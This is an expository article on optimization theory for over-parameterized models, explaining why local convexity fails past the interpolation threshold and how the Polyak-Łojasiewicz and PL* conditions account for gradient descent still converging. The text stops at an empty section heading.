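# Loss of local convexity past the interpolation threshold, and why gradient methods can still work

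## Fitting data exactly, and what convexity guarantees

Training a machine learning model means adjusting numbers called parameters until the model's outputs come close to known targets. A large neural network has billions of parameters. The standard training methods, gradient descent and its relatives, take small steps downhill using only the slope of an error function at the current parameters. The classical explanation of why these steps lead to a good solution relies on convexity, which roughly means that the error surface is shaped like a bowl. A model with more parameters than it needs to fit its data generally lacks this property, even very close to a perfect solution, yet gradient methods routinely train such models.

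### Training as a system of equations

Write w for the list of p parameters and f(w; x) for the model's output on an input x. Fitting the data exactly means finding a w for which f(w; xᵢ) = yᵢ on every training example. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, stack these conditions into one system,

F(w) = y,

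with n equations in p unknowns. A model with several outputs contributes one equation per output, so 50,000 images sorted into ten classes give n = 500,000. Since the equations rarely have a solution in closed form, training minimizes the square loss instead:

L(w) = ½‖F(w) − y‖².

This is half the squared length of the residual r = F(w) − y, the vector of differences between outputs and targets. The loss is zero exactly when the model fits every example, and the name for that is interpolation. Gradient descent starts from some initial setting, usually a random one, and repeats the update

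wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ),

where η is the step size. Practitioners mostly run the stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. For classification they also tend to prefer the cross-entropy loss, which, as Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, points out, reaches zero only at infinity. The square loss keeps its solutions at finite parameter values, and most of the theory assumes it for that reason.

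The Jacobian J is the n-by-p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th output with respect to the j-th parameter. The tangent kernel is the n-by-n matrix K = JJᵀ. For example, take the model f(w; x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one training example with features x = (3, 4) and target 10. Then J is the row (3, 4), and K is 3² + 4² = 25. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, which here is r times (3, 4), and its squared length is 25r².

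The same calculation gives ‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr for any model, linear or not. This is at least 2λ_min(K)L, so the smallest eigenvalue of K, λ_min(K), limits how flat the loss can be while some error remains. J and K are constant in a linear model but change with w in a nonlinear one.

### Where exact fitting begins

The toy model fits its single example exactly at every point on the line 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 10. Adding a second example with features (4, −3) and target 5 leaves only w = (2, 1). A third example with features (1, 1) can then be fit exactly only if its target is 3. For a linear model, the interpolation threshold (the size at which a model can first fit arbitrary targets exactly) is therefore p = n. When p > n, the model is over-parameterized.

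Even for linear models, this count assumes that no feature is a combination of the others. A duplicated feature adds a parameter but doesn't let the model fit anything new. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) analyses two models, and in both the threshold is where the rank of the feature matrix (the number of independent directions in it) equals the number of data points.

For neural networks, p = n is an even rougher guide, partly because networks contain redundant parameters. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and a squaring nonlinearity. With d inputs and h hidden units, such a network has p = dh parameters, but its output depends on them only through a symmetric d-by-d matrix, which has about d²/2 free entries. A second network of the same kind generates noiseless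 targets, so an exact fit always exists, and the threshold is the number of examples at which the fitted matrix becomes unique. If both networks have at least d hidden units, the threshold is n ≈ d²/2, however many units one adds. A network with h = 10d therefore has about twenty times as many parameters as there are examples at the threshold.

How many samples a network can fit exactly depends on the data as well as the architecture. According to *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020), networks built from the common ReLU nonlinearity can fit about as many arbitrary real-valued targets as they have parameters. With yes/no labels and well-spaced inputs, they can fit more, by a factor of roughly the depth. On suitably structured data, a network of fixed size may be able to fit any number of samples. In an experiment in *Memorization With Neural Nets*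 (2023), the width needed for an exact fit rose until the training set reached about 800,000 samples and then stayed constant.

Theorems about what a network could fit also don't establish what training will find. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples training can fit. They trained a network on a small sample, started again with a larger one whenever it classified every example correctly, and continued until it failed. To make sure they had not stopped too early, they checked that the gradient was small, that the loss had settled and that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) had no negative eigenvalues. Standard optimizers often fitted far fewer examples than the network had parameters. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, could fit more correctly labelled images than they had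 parameters, but many fewer once the labels were random. Stochastic gradient descent fitted more correctly labelled examples than full-batch gradient descent did. These results count correctly classified examples, a looser requirement than zero square loss on every output, so they do not convert directly into n. They do show that the practical threshold depends on the labels and the optimizer, not only on the number of parameters.

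Another approach is to measure how much information a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style language models on random bit strings, which can only be memorized, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, around 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold less than 4 gigabytes. A large model is therefore not necessarily over-parameterized, because its training set may be far larger than what it can memorize.

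### What convexity buys

Some assumption about the shape of the loss is unavoidable. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) gives a standard negative result for functions on a p-dimensional unit cube when we know only a bound on how fast they vary. If the function can change by at most one unit as every coordinate moves across its full range, then getting within 0.05 of the minimum can take 10ᵖ evaluations in the worst case. Access to gradients does not avoid this problem. A local method needs an assumption that lets information at one point constrain the function far away, and convexity is one such assumption.

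A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a function with continuous second derivatives, this is equivalent to the Hessian having no negative eigenvalues anywhere. Strong convexity requires every eigenvalue to be at least some α > 0, so the function curves upward by a minimum amount in every direction. In optimization theory, a function is called β-smooth if no eigenvalue exceeds β, which limits how much the gradient can change over a step of a given length.

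Two guarantees follow, and they are the ones at stake past the interpolation threshold. The first is that every local minimum of a convex function is global. A differentiable convex function lies above each of its tangent planes, and where the gradient is zero the tangent plane is horizontal, so no other point can be lower. The other guarantee is about speed. Let w* be the minimizer of a smooth, strongly convex loss and w⁺ the point one step after w. Expanding the square gives

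‖w⁺ − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2η⟨∇L(w), w − w*⟩ + η²‖∇L(w)‖².

The middle term is progress and the last term is the cost of overshooting. For a convex function, smoothness implies that ‖∇L(w)‖² is at most β⟨∇L(w), w − w*⟩, so with η = 1/β the cost cancels no more than half of the progress. Strong convexity implies that the inner product ⟨∇L(w), w − w*⟩ is at least α‖w − w*‖². Putting these together,

‖w⁺ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)‖w − w*‖², where κ = β/α.

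The ratio κ, called the condition number, compares the largest curvature with the smallest. Shrinkage by a fixed factor per step is called linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially with the number of steps. Chewi uses the bound to show that 2κ log(‖w₀ − w*‖/ε) steps suffice to come within ε of the minimizer. Reducing the distance a thousandfold takes at most about 1,400 steps when κ = 100 and about 140,000 when κ = 10,000. If the function is convex but not strongly convex, the general guarantee is far slower, with an error in the loss proportional to 1/N after N steps.

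### Local convexity below the threshold

Neural networks and other nonlinear models do not have convex losses. Below the threshold, however, the loss is typically convex near each of its minima, which was enough for the classical theory of nonlinear least squares. Consider a model with one parameter and two equations, w = 0 and w² = 1. No value of w satisfies both. The loss is ½(w² + (w² − 1)²), and its second derivative, 6w² − 1, is negative around w = 0, so the loss is not convex as a whole. Its two minima lie at w ≈ ±0.71, where the second derivative equals 2. Within 0.1 of either minimum, the second derivative stays between about 1.2 and 2.9, so the loss is strongly convex there with a condition number of about 2.4. Gradient descent that starts in this interval with a suitable step size moves closer to the minimum at every step, so it stays in the interval and converges linearly.

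Liu and colleagues give the general argument, which has the same form. With more equations than unknowns, minima are generically isolated points with a positive definite Hessian, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. The eigenvalues of a continuous Hessian vary continuously, so if the smallest is λ at the minimum, it stays above λ/2 in some small ball around that point. The loss is strongly convex on that ball, and the convergence proof applies unchanged.

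"Generically" excludes special cases such as w⁴, which has an isolated minimum at zero but no curvature there. A slight change to the function usually removes such a coincidence. Exceptions caused by symmetry are harder to remove. In the quadratic networks of Martin and colleagues, rotating the hidden units' weight vectors among themselves does not change the output, so with two or more hidden units, a minimum normally belongs to a continuous family regardless of the amount of data. Below the threshold, local convexity is the normal case for nonlinear least squares, but some neural networks are exceptions.

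The guarantee is also only local. It describes how fast a method converges once it is near a minimum, and that minimum may be a poor one. Belkin sees little hope that a local method will reach the global optimum in a landscape with many isolated minima.

### Why linear models stay convex

The loss can be convex even when a model has more parameters than equations. For a linear model, the Hessian of the loss is JᵀJ at every point, so the curvature in any direction v is vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖², which is never negative. In the toy model with one example, the Hessian has eigenvalues 25 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the line of solutions, where the loss does not change. In general, the solution set of a linear model with p > n and independent equations is a subspace of dimension p − n, shifted away from the origin, and the loss forms a straight trough around it.

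A straight trough is convex but not strongly convex, so the general theory guarantees only the slow 1/N rate. But Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) recall in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* that gradient descent converges linearly on least squares, even though the problem can have infinitely many solutions with as few as two features. The gradient Jᵀr is always a combination of the rows of J, so the iterates never move along the flat directions, and the missing curvature there doesn't slow convergence. The residual follows rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK)rₜ, where I is the identity matrix, and shrinks at a rate set by the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K.

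In the toy model K = 25, so each step of size 1/50 halves the residual, and a single step of size 1/25 removes it. Starting from the origin, the larger step reaches (1.2, 1.6), the point on the solution line nearest to the start. Starting from (1, 0), it reaches (1.84, 1.12), another exact solution. Fast convergence evidently does not require a unique minimum or strong convexity.

The solutions of a nonlinear model, unlike those of a linear model, generally form a curved surface. The loss then cannot be convex even on a tiny ball around one of them, so both classical guarantees can no longer be derived from convexity.

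Researchers have taken three views of the loss of local convexity. Liu and colleagues advocate replacing convexity with the PL* condition, an inequality that requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is large. A second view is that convexity survives in a restricted form, because near well-behaved solutions the loss still curves strictly upward in every direction perpendicular to the solution set. Rebjock and Boumal, in work cited by Karimi and colleagues, showed that near a minimum this property is equivalent to an inequality of the same type as PL*. A third view is that the gradient inequality fails near many solutions, so it cannot fully explain why training works.

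## Why local convexity disappears past the interpolation threshold

Suppose a model has two parameters, its output is their product, w₁w₂, and it has a single target of 1. This is about the smallest neural network with a hidden layer, with one input fixed at 1, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. Its exact solutions form a hyperbola, which *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) also uses as its example of an over-parameterized problem. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both solutions, so the loss is zero at each. Halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the output is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.16. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex loss can't rise between two points where it is zero.

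The loss is also non-convex in every ball around (1, 1), however small. The solutions (a, 1/a) and (1/a, a) both approach (1, 1) as a approaches 1, but for any positive a other than 1, both coordinates of their midpoint exceed 1, so the midpoint is not a solution. Liu and colleagues call this essential non-convexity and argue that it is normal past the interpolation threshold. One of their arguments is about the shape of the solution set, and the other is about the Hessian.

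### The geometric argument

If the loss is convex on some ball around an exact solution, then the solutions inside the ball form a convex set. At any point on the line segment between two of these solutions, the loss is at most a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, which are both zero. The loss is never negative, so it is zero at that point too, and the point is also a solution.

If the solutions also form a smooth surface of dimension k, that surface must be flat within the ball, because a convex set of dimension k lies inside a k-dimensional plane. So the loss can be convex near a solution only if the solution set is flat there. The remaining step in ruling out convexity is to show that the solution set normally has positive dimension and is curved.

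The solution set typically has dimension p − n, because each of the n training equations removes one dimension from the p-dimensional parameter space. Liao and Poggio (2017) made this count in *Theory of Deep Learning II* for networks with polynomial nonlinearities, whose training equations are polynomials in the weights. If such a system has any solution, its complex solutions form a set of dimension at least p − n, and for a randomly chosen system the dimension is exactly p − n with probability one. This result is limited because weights are real numbers, and a polynomial system can have complex solutions but no real ones.

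Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a version for real parameters and any network whose output varies smoothly with them. The solution set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. By Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, the Jacobian J has full row rank (rank n) at every exact solution for almost every vector of targets. The implicit function theorem then gives the smooth surface. The product model shows why the targets may need to change. Its solutions for a target of 0 are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, where J vanishes, but changing the target to 0.01 turns the solution set into a smooth hyperbola.

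Whether any solution exists is a separate question. Cooper proved that one does when the network has one output, a smooth relative of ReLU as its nonlinearity, and at least as many units in its last hidden layer as there are training examples. The construction projects the inputs onto a line on which they all remain distinct, then sets the units' thresholds so that the first unit responds to every example, the second to all but the first, and so on. The matrix of responses is then triangular and invertible, so some choice of output weights fits every target. A follow-up paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), suggests that solutions exist at much smaller widths. The count of free directions has become a common starting point for other work. For example, *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), which develops a method for sampling minima, assumes there are at least p −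 n.

Cooper's theorem leaves the curvature open, since a flat plane would satisfy it too. Liu and colleagues attribute the curvature to the nonlinearity of the equations, without proving that it occurs in every network. A short calculation shows what flatness would require. Let w* be a solution where J has full row rank, and let v be a direction along the solution set, so that Jv = 0. A path that stays on the solution set has the form w* + tv + ½t²a + …, where a describes how it bends. The outputs must not change along the path, and at second order in t this requires

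Ja = −q(v), where the i-th entry of q(v) is vᵀHᵢv

and Hᵢ is the Hessian of the i-th output. If q(v) is not zero, a cannot be zero either, and the path has to bend. A flat solution set needs q(v) = 0 for every such v, which amounts to n(p − n)(p − n + 1)/2 separate conditions at each point. With n = 100 and p = 1,000, that is about 40 million. A model could meet them all because of some special structure, but hardly by accident.

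For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, local convexity fails at every exact solution where some hidden unit contributes to the output on at least one training example. Multiplying that unit's incoming weights by some c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the network's output unchanged, so rescaling the unit by c and by 1/c gives two more solutions. At their midpoint, the unit's contribution is multiplied by ((c + 1/c)/2)², which exceeds 1 when c ≠ 1. This changes the output on that training example, so the midpoint is not a solution. Since c can be arbitrarily close to 1, the loss is not convex on any ball around the original solution. The rescaled solutions again form a hyperbola, one for each active hidden unit. The argument uses no derivatives, so the kink in the ReLU does not matter, and it holds regardless of how p compares with n.

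### The Hessian argument

Differentiating the square loss twice gives a Hessian with two parts:

∇²L = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ,

where rᵢ is the i-th residual. The first part never has a negative eigenvalue, and its rank is at most n. The second part depends on the signs of the residuals.

At an exact solution the residuals are zero, so the Hessian reduces to JᵀJ. Cooper showed that when J has full row rank, this Hessian has exactly n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero eigenvalues, which is consistent with convexity. But a small step away from the solution can make the residuals nonzero and bring back the Hessian's residual term, and even a small residual term can turn some of the zero eigenvalues negative.

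Take again a direction v with Jv = 0 at the solution, and move from w* to w* + tδ for some small t. The curvature of the loss along v now has a contribution from each part:

- The first part contributes ‖Jv‖², evaluated at the new point. Since Jv was zero at w* and J has changed by an amount proportional to t, this is of order t².
- The residual at the new point is approximately tJδ, so the second part contributes about t⟨Jδ, q(v)⟩, which is of order t.

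Unless ⟨Jδ, q(v)⟩ is zero, the second contribution dominates for small t and changes sign when t does, so the loss curves upward along v on one side of the solution and downward on the other. When J has full row rank and q(v) is not zero, we can choose δ so that Jδ = −q(v). The curvature along v is then about −t‖q(v)‖², which is negative for every small positive t.

The vector q(v) also determines whether the solution set bends, so both arguments depend on the same property. Convexity also fails in the same place in both, since a chord between two nearby solutions passes through the side of the solution set where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

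### The product example in numbers

For L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², write s = w₁w₂. The Jacobian is the row (w₂, w₁), and the Hessian of the output has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Adding the two parts gives a Hessian for the loss with w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal and 2s − 1 in the other two entries. Its determinant is

s² − (2s − 1)² = (1 − s)(3s − 1).

This determinant is negative for every s above 1, so the symmetric two-by-two matrix has one negative eigenvalue. On the other side of the hyperbola, for s between ⅓ and 1, both eigenvalues are positive.

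| Point (w₁, w₂) | Output s | Determinant | Smaller eigenvalue | Larger eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.71 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 2.03 |
| (1.1, 1) | 1.1 | −0.23 | −0.10 | 2.31 |

The negative eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to the distance from the solution and reaches zero only at the solution. It is also small compared with the positive one, and gradient descent from (1.1, 1) with a moderate step size still converges quickly. Liu and colleagues think the loss of local convexity matters little for gradient methods.

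### The formal statement

Liu and colleagues state this precisely in Proposition 2 of the 2021 version of their paper, which is Proposition 3 in the journal version. Let w* be an exact solution of a system with p > n. If J is not zero at w* and the Hessian of at least one output has rank greater than 2n there, then the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of w*.

The condition on J makes the residual change sign around the solution. Without it, the residual can have the same sign on all sides. For example, if the model's single output is w₁² + … + w_p² and the target is 0, the only solution is the origin. J = 0 there, and the loss, half the square of the output, is convex. Liu and colleagues remark that there is no reason to expect J to be zero at a solution.

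With several equations, however, a nonzero J is not enough. For example, the two outputs w₁ and w₂² + … + w_p², both with target 0 and with p ≥ 6, meet the stated conditions at the origin, because the first row of J is nonzero and the Hessian of the second output has rank p − 1 ≥ 5, which exceeds 2n = 4. Yet the loss, ½w₁² + ½(w₂² + … + w_p²)², is convex. The residual of the second output never becomes negative, because the second row of J is zero. The proposition should therefore require J to have full row rank, which holds for almost all targets by Sard's theorem.

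The rank condition guarantees a direction v with Jv = 0 and q(v) ≠ 0. When J has rank n, the directions with Jv = 0 form a subspace of dimension p − n. If vᵀHᵢv were zero throughout that subspace, then in suitable coordinates Hᵢ would have a (p − n) × (p − n) block of zeros, and all its nonzero entries would lie in the remaining n rows and n columns. Its rank would then be at most 2n, so if Hᵢ has a higher rank, some v in the subspace must have vᵀHᵢv ≠ 0.

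This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the product example, n = 1 and the output's Hessian has rank 2, which is not greater than 2n, so the proposition doesn't cover it. A p-by-p matrix cannot have rank above p, so the proposition never applies when n < p ≤ 2n. For neural networks, it starts to apply even further past the threshold. In a network with one hidden layer of h smooth units, each unit adds at most 2 to the rank of an output's Hessian, because its contribution on a given example depends on its parameters only through its total input and its outgoing weight. The rank is then at most 2h, so the condition requires more hidden units than constraints (h > n). If the inputs have 784 features, as small images of handwritten digits do, a network that meets this requirement has at least 785 parameters per constraint. The argument through q(v) needs only one suitable direction,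 which can exist as soon as p = n + 1.

### At the threshold, and exceptions beyond it

When p = n, J is a square matrix. If it has full rank at a solution, no direction v satisfies Jv = 0, so JᵀJ has only positive eigenvalues. The solution is then an isolated point, and the loss is strongly convex on some ball around it, just as below the threshold. For instance, adding the equation w₁ − w₂ = 0 to the product example leaves only the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both eigenvalues of the Hessian equal 2 at each. Both eigenvalues are also positive at (1.1, 1), where the Hessian of the original loss had a negative eigenvalue.

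Liao and Poggio used Bézout's theorem to bound the number of solutions in this case. Unless the system is degenerate, the number of solutions to n polynomial equations in n unknowns is at most the product of their degrees. Here the bound is 2 × 1 = 2, and there are exactly two solutions. For a deep polynomial network fitted to a standard set of images, they put the number at up to 2 to the power of 100,000. So the loss can be locally convex at the threshold and still have an enormous number of separate solutions. Removing one equation or adding one parameter normally turns these isolated points into curves.

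ReLU networks don't follow this pattern at p = n. Rescaling an active hidden unit leaves every output unchanged, so Jv = 0 for some nonzero v, and J cannot have rank p at an exact solution.

Linear models are the main exception past the threshold, because the second part of their Hessian is always zero. A neural network counts as a linear model if training adjusts only the weights of a linear output layer.

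A nonlinear model can also be an exception if its solution set is flat. For example, if the output is w₁/√(1 + w₂) and the target is 0, the solutions near the origin form the line w₁ = 0, and the loss, ½w₁²/(1 + w₂), is convex wherever w₂ > −1. At the origin, J is nonzero and the output's Hessian has rank 2. Liu and colleagues require only a rank above one when they sketch the argument for one equation, before stating their proposition. This example shows that a rank above one is not enough and that the sketch should use the proposition's stronger condition.

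A flat solution set is compatible with local convexity but does not guarantee it. If the product model has target 0 instead of 1, the solutions near (0, 1) also form a straight line, w₁ = 0. Neither argument applies here, because q(v) is zero on the solution set. But the loss is now ½(w₁w₂)², and the determinant of its Hessian is −3(w₁w₂)². This is negative everywhere off the axes, so the loss is not convex on any ball around (0, 1).

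The choice of loss can also create exceptions. Unlike the square loss, the hinge loss used by some classifiers is zero whenever every example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary by at least a set margin. If every example exceeds the margin, small changes to the parameters leave the loss at zero, so it is constant, and trivially convex, on a small ball around them.

### Earlier results on the jamming transition

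Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), a group of physicists, had already studied how the Hessian changes at the threshold for the hinge loss. Their paper, *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compared training to packing particles into a box. At low density the particles can avoid each other, but above a critical density some of them must overlap, and the packing becomes rigid, or jams. The parameters correspond to the particles' positions, and a training example that falls short of the margin corresponds to a pair of overlapping particles. Adding examples or removing parameters corresponds to raising the density.

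They split the Hessian into the same two parts as Liu and colleagues later did, but used them to study when training can get stuck at a minimum with positive loss. Suppose that u of the n examples fall short of the margin at such a minimum. Only these examples contribute to the Hessian, so its first part has rank at most u and is zero on a subspace of dimension at least p − u. If the second part has more than u negative eigenvalues, some direction in that subspace has negative curvature, so the point cannot be a minimum. A smooth network can therefore get stuck only if u, and hence n, is at least the number of negative eigenvalues of the second part.

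For random data and ReLU units, Geiger and colleagues argue that half of those eigenvalues are negative. After correcting for the kinks in the ReLU, they conclude that a network with more than about four parameters per example should not get stuck. Their argument is heuristic rather than a theorem, and it assumes that the fraction of negative eigenvalues does not vanish in large networks and that the output stays sensitive to nearly all the parameters during training, which they checked in experiments. A badly initialized network can violate the second assumption and get stuck at any size.

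The negative eigenvalues of the second part of the Hessian thus help eliminate bad minima when there are many parameters, but they also make the loss non-convex around good minima.

Geiger and colleagues found a sharp transition when they trained networks of three depths, each with about 8,000 parameters, on random inputs with random yes/no labels. With fewer than 2.8 examples per parameter, training satisfied every example. Above 2.9, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped to about 0.75 per parameter. On images of handwritten digits labeled odd or even, it jumped to about 0.5. Because both values are below one, the first part of the Hessian had zero eigenvalues even on the under-parameterized side. For random data, these made up about a quarter of the total. A gap separated the zero eigenvalues from the positive ones. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020), a later review, describes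 the same pattern and notes that it also appears in packings of ellipses but not of spheres.

Just below this transition, then, the curvature in many directions comes only from the second part, whose eigenvalues shrink in proportion to the square root of the loss, so any remaining local convexity is already weak before the loss reaches zero. The square loss differs because every example with a nonzero residual contributes to JᵀJ, which can keep full rank up to p = n.

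At the end of training, ReLU networks had about one negative eigenvalue for every ten parameters, either because the kinks held the parameters in place or because training had not fully converged. A smooth network with 2,232 parameters and 11,000 random examples still had 11 negative eigenvalues after 10 million steps and 6 after 100 million, none below −0.000004. All these measurements were taken at the end of training in under-parameterized networks, so they don't test the claim of Liu and colleagues, which concerns the neighbourhood of an exact solution in over-parameterized networks. Liu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work on the change from local convexity to essential non-convexity.

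## The view that a gradient inequality should replace convexity

Liu and colleagues conclude from the curvature of the solution set that convexity is "not the right framework" for over-parameterized models, even locally. Belkin counts this among the key lessons of deep learning for optimization. In their view, fast convergence depends on a steep slope wherever the loss is high, not on a bowl shape. An inequality about the gradient can guarantee that slope directly, even when the solutions lie on a curve.

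The product model, with the same loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² as before, illustrates this view when gradient descent starts from (1.5, 1) with step size 0.2. The model's tangent kernel is the single number K = w₁² + w₂².

| Step | (w₁, w₂) | Loss | K | Smaller Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 1) | 0.125 | 3.25 | −0.47 |
| 1 | (1.4, 0.85) | 0.018 | 2.68 | −0.17 |
| 2 | (1.368, 0.797) | 0.004 | 2.51 | −0.08 |
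| 3 | (1.353, 0.772) | 0.001 | 2.43 | −0.04 |

The output w₁w₂ stays above 1, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every iterate. The loss still falls by more than 70% at each step. An update multiplies the residual by roughly 1 − 0.2K, much as it would in a linear model, so K determines how fast the loss falls.

### An inequality from 1963

Polyak (1963), in *Gradient methods for minimizing functionals*, proved that gradient descent converges linearly on any smooth function that satisfies

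½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L*)

for some μ > 0, where L* is the lowest value of the function. The inequality puts a floor under the size of the gradient and leaves its direction free. If the gradient is zero, the left side vanishes, so L(w) = L* and the point is a global minimum. There can be any number of such minima, and they can form a curve.

In the same year, while working on a different problem, Łojasiewicz showed that every real-analytic function (one that equals a convergent power series around each point) satisfies an inequality of this kind near each of its critical points, though the exponent on the gradient may differ. Karimi and colleagues mention a third 1963 paper, by Leżański, which used such a condition to prove linear convergence in infinite-dimensional spaces.

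The inequality got its current name much later, through Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt's *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016). They arrived at it while looking for the simplest possible proof that gradient descent converges linearly on least squares, and at first called it "strong invexity" (a function is invex if all its stationary points are global minima). That term already had another meaning, and while looking into it they found that the condition was half a century old. It has been called the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition ever since.

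One of their examples is the function x² + 3 sin²(x). Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos(2x), turns negative just beyond |x| = 0.95, so an argument from local convexity covers only a short interval around the minimum. The PL condition holds on the whole line with μ = 1/32. Since the second derivative never exceeds 8, gradient descent with step size 1/8 removes at least 1/256 of the remaining loss per step from any starting point. The "local phase" of training, when fast convergence sets in, can therefore begin far outside the convex region around the minimum.

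### How the related conditions compare

By 2016 the literature contained many substitutes for strong convexity, often with longer proofs and overlapping names. Karimi and colleagues ordered strong convexity and six of these substitutes by strength. Their 2026 retrospective covers ten conditions. In the table, w̄ is the minimizer nearest to w, and μ is a positive constant that may differ from row to row.

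| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong convexity | L(v) ≥ L(w) + ⟨∇L(w), v − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖v − w‖² for every pair of points |
| Essential strong convexity | The same inequality, but only for pairs that share a nearest minimizer |
| Weak strong convexity | The same inequality, but only with v = w̄ |
| Quasar strong convexity | Weak strong convexity with the inner product multiplied by 1/γ, for some γ between 0 and 1 |
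| Strong quasi-convexity | Between any two points, L stays below the higher endpoint by a margin proportional to their squared distance |
| Strong star quasi-convexity | The same margin, but only on segments from w to w̄ |
| Restricted secant inequality | ⟨∇L(w), w − w̄⟩ ≥ μ‖w − w̄‖², so a small step downhill brings w closer to w̄ |
| Error bound | ‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ μ‖w − w̄‖, so the gradient grows at least in proportion to the distance |
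| PL condition | ½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L*), so the gradient is large wherever the loss is |
| Quadratic growth | L(w) − L* ≥ (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖², so the loss rises at least quadratically with distance |

For functions whose gradient changes at a bounded rate, two chains of implications start from strong convexity and meet at the restricted secant inequality:

- strong convexity ⇒ essential strong convexity ⇒ weak strong convexity ⇒ restricted secant inequality
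- strong convexity ⇒ strong quasi-convexity ⇒ restricted secant inequality

From there a single chain continues:

- restricted secant inequality ⇒ PL condition ⇒ quadratic growth

Quasar strong convexity and strong star quasi-convexity are both equivalent to the restricted secant inequality, and the error bound is equivalent to the PL condition. None of the one-way implications among the conditions can be reversed in general. Karimi and colleagues showed this with counterexamples that Google's AI model Gemini helped them construct. For convex functions, all the conditions from weak strong convexity down to quadratic growth are equivalent.

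Strong convexity and strong quasi-convexity allow only one minimizer, which rules them out past the interpolation threshold. Quadratic growth is too weak because it permits local minima that are not global. Of the ten conditions, the PL condition and its equivalent are the weakest that still guarantee linear convergence to a global minimum.

A function that Karimi and colleagues call the "toilet flush" shows how much weaker the PL condition is than the restricted secant inequality. In polar coordinates it is r²(1 + ½ sin(θ − 10 log r)), a bowl with a spiral groove and a single minimum at the origin. At the point (0.98, −0.20), the inner product of the gradient with the direction away from the origin is about −3.1, so a small gradient descent step moves away from the minimum. The function still satisfies the PL condition, and gradient descent converges linearly by following the groove.

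### From PL to PL*

The PL condition is difficult to apply to neural networks for two reasons. First, checking it at a point requires knowing L*, the lowest value of the loss anywhere, whereas convexity can be checked point by point using the Hessian. Belkin suspects that this is why optimization researchers did not use the condition more widely. Second, the condition cannot hold everywhere, since typical deep networks have stationary points that are not global minima, as Karimi and colleagues pointed out in 2016.

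The PL* condition removes both. It sets L* to zero, the value at an exact fit, and requires

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w)

only on a chosen region of parameter space. For the square loss, the tangent kernel then supplies μ. Since ‖∇L‖² equals rᵀKr, where r is the residual,

½‖∇L‖² = ½rᵀKr ≥ λ_min(K)·L.

If λ_min(K) is at least μ throughout a region, the loss satisfies PL* there with constant μ. In the product model, PL* therefore holds with μ = 1 everywhere outside the unit circle. This region includes every point where the output exceeds 1, even though the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at each of those points.

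The PL condition's connection with systems of equations is older than deep learning theory. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization*, a 2020 survey, describes it as a condition that nonlinear systems satisfy naturally. In *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, Garrigos and Gower (2024) give the same derivation for nonlinear models, but they assume a lower bound on λ_min(K) over the entire parameter space, which they themselves regard as naive. Liu and colleagues restrict the bound to a region and argue that suitable regions are common.

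PL* becomes possible at about the same number of parameters at which local convexity is lost. When p < n, the n-by-n matrix K has rank at most p, so it is singular. Some nonzero residual r then satisfies Kr = 0, and for the corresponding targets the gradient is zero even though the loss is positive. Liu and colleagues conclude that only models with at least as many parameters as constraints can satisfy PL* for every choice of targets. For example, the two equations w = 0 and w² = 1 constrain a single parameter. Near the minima of their loss, w ≈ ±0.71, the loss is strongly convex and the original PL condition holds. But at the minima the gradient is zero while the loss is 0.375, so PL* fails.

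The derivation extends to other losses. If the loss satisfies a PL inequality with constant μ_C as a function of the model's outputs, the chain rule gives a PL inequality in the parameters with constant μ_C·λ_min(K). *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) uses this argument and cites cross-entropy as a loss that satisfies the first inequality without being strongly convex. With hard yes/no labels, cross-entropy can satisfy it only while the outputs stay bounded. As the loss on a correctly classified example approaches zero, its gradient becomes about as small as the loss, so the squared gradient becomes far smaller than the loss.

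### Linear convergence along a path of finite length

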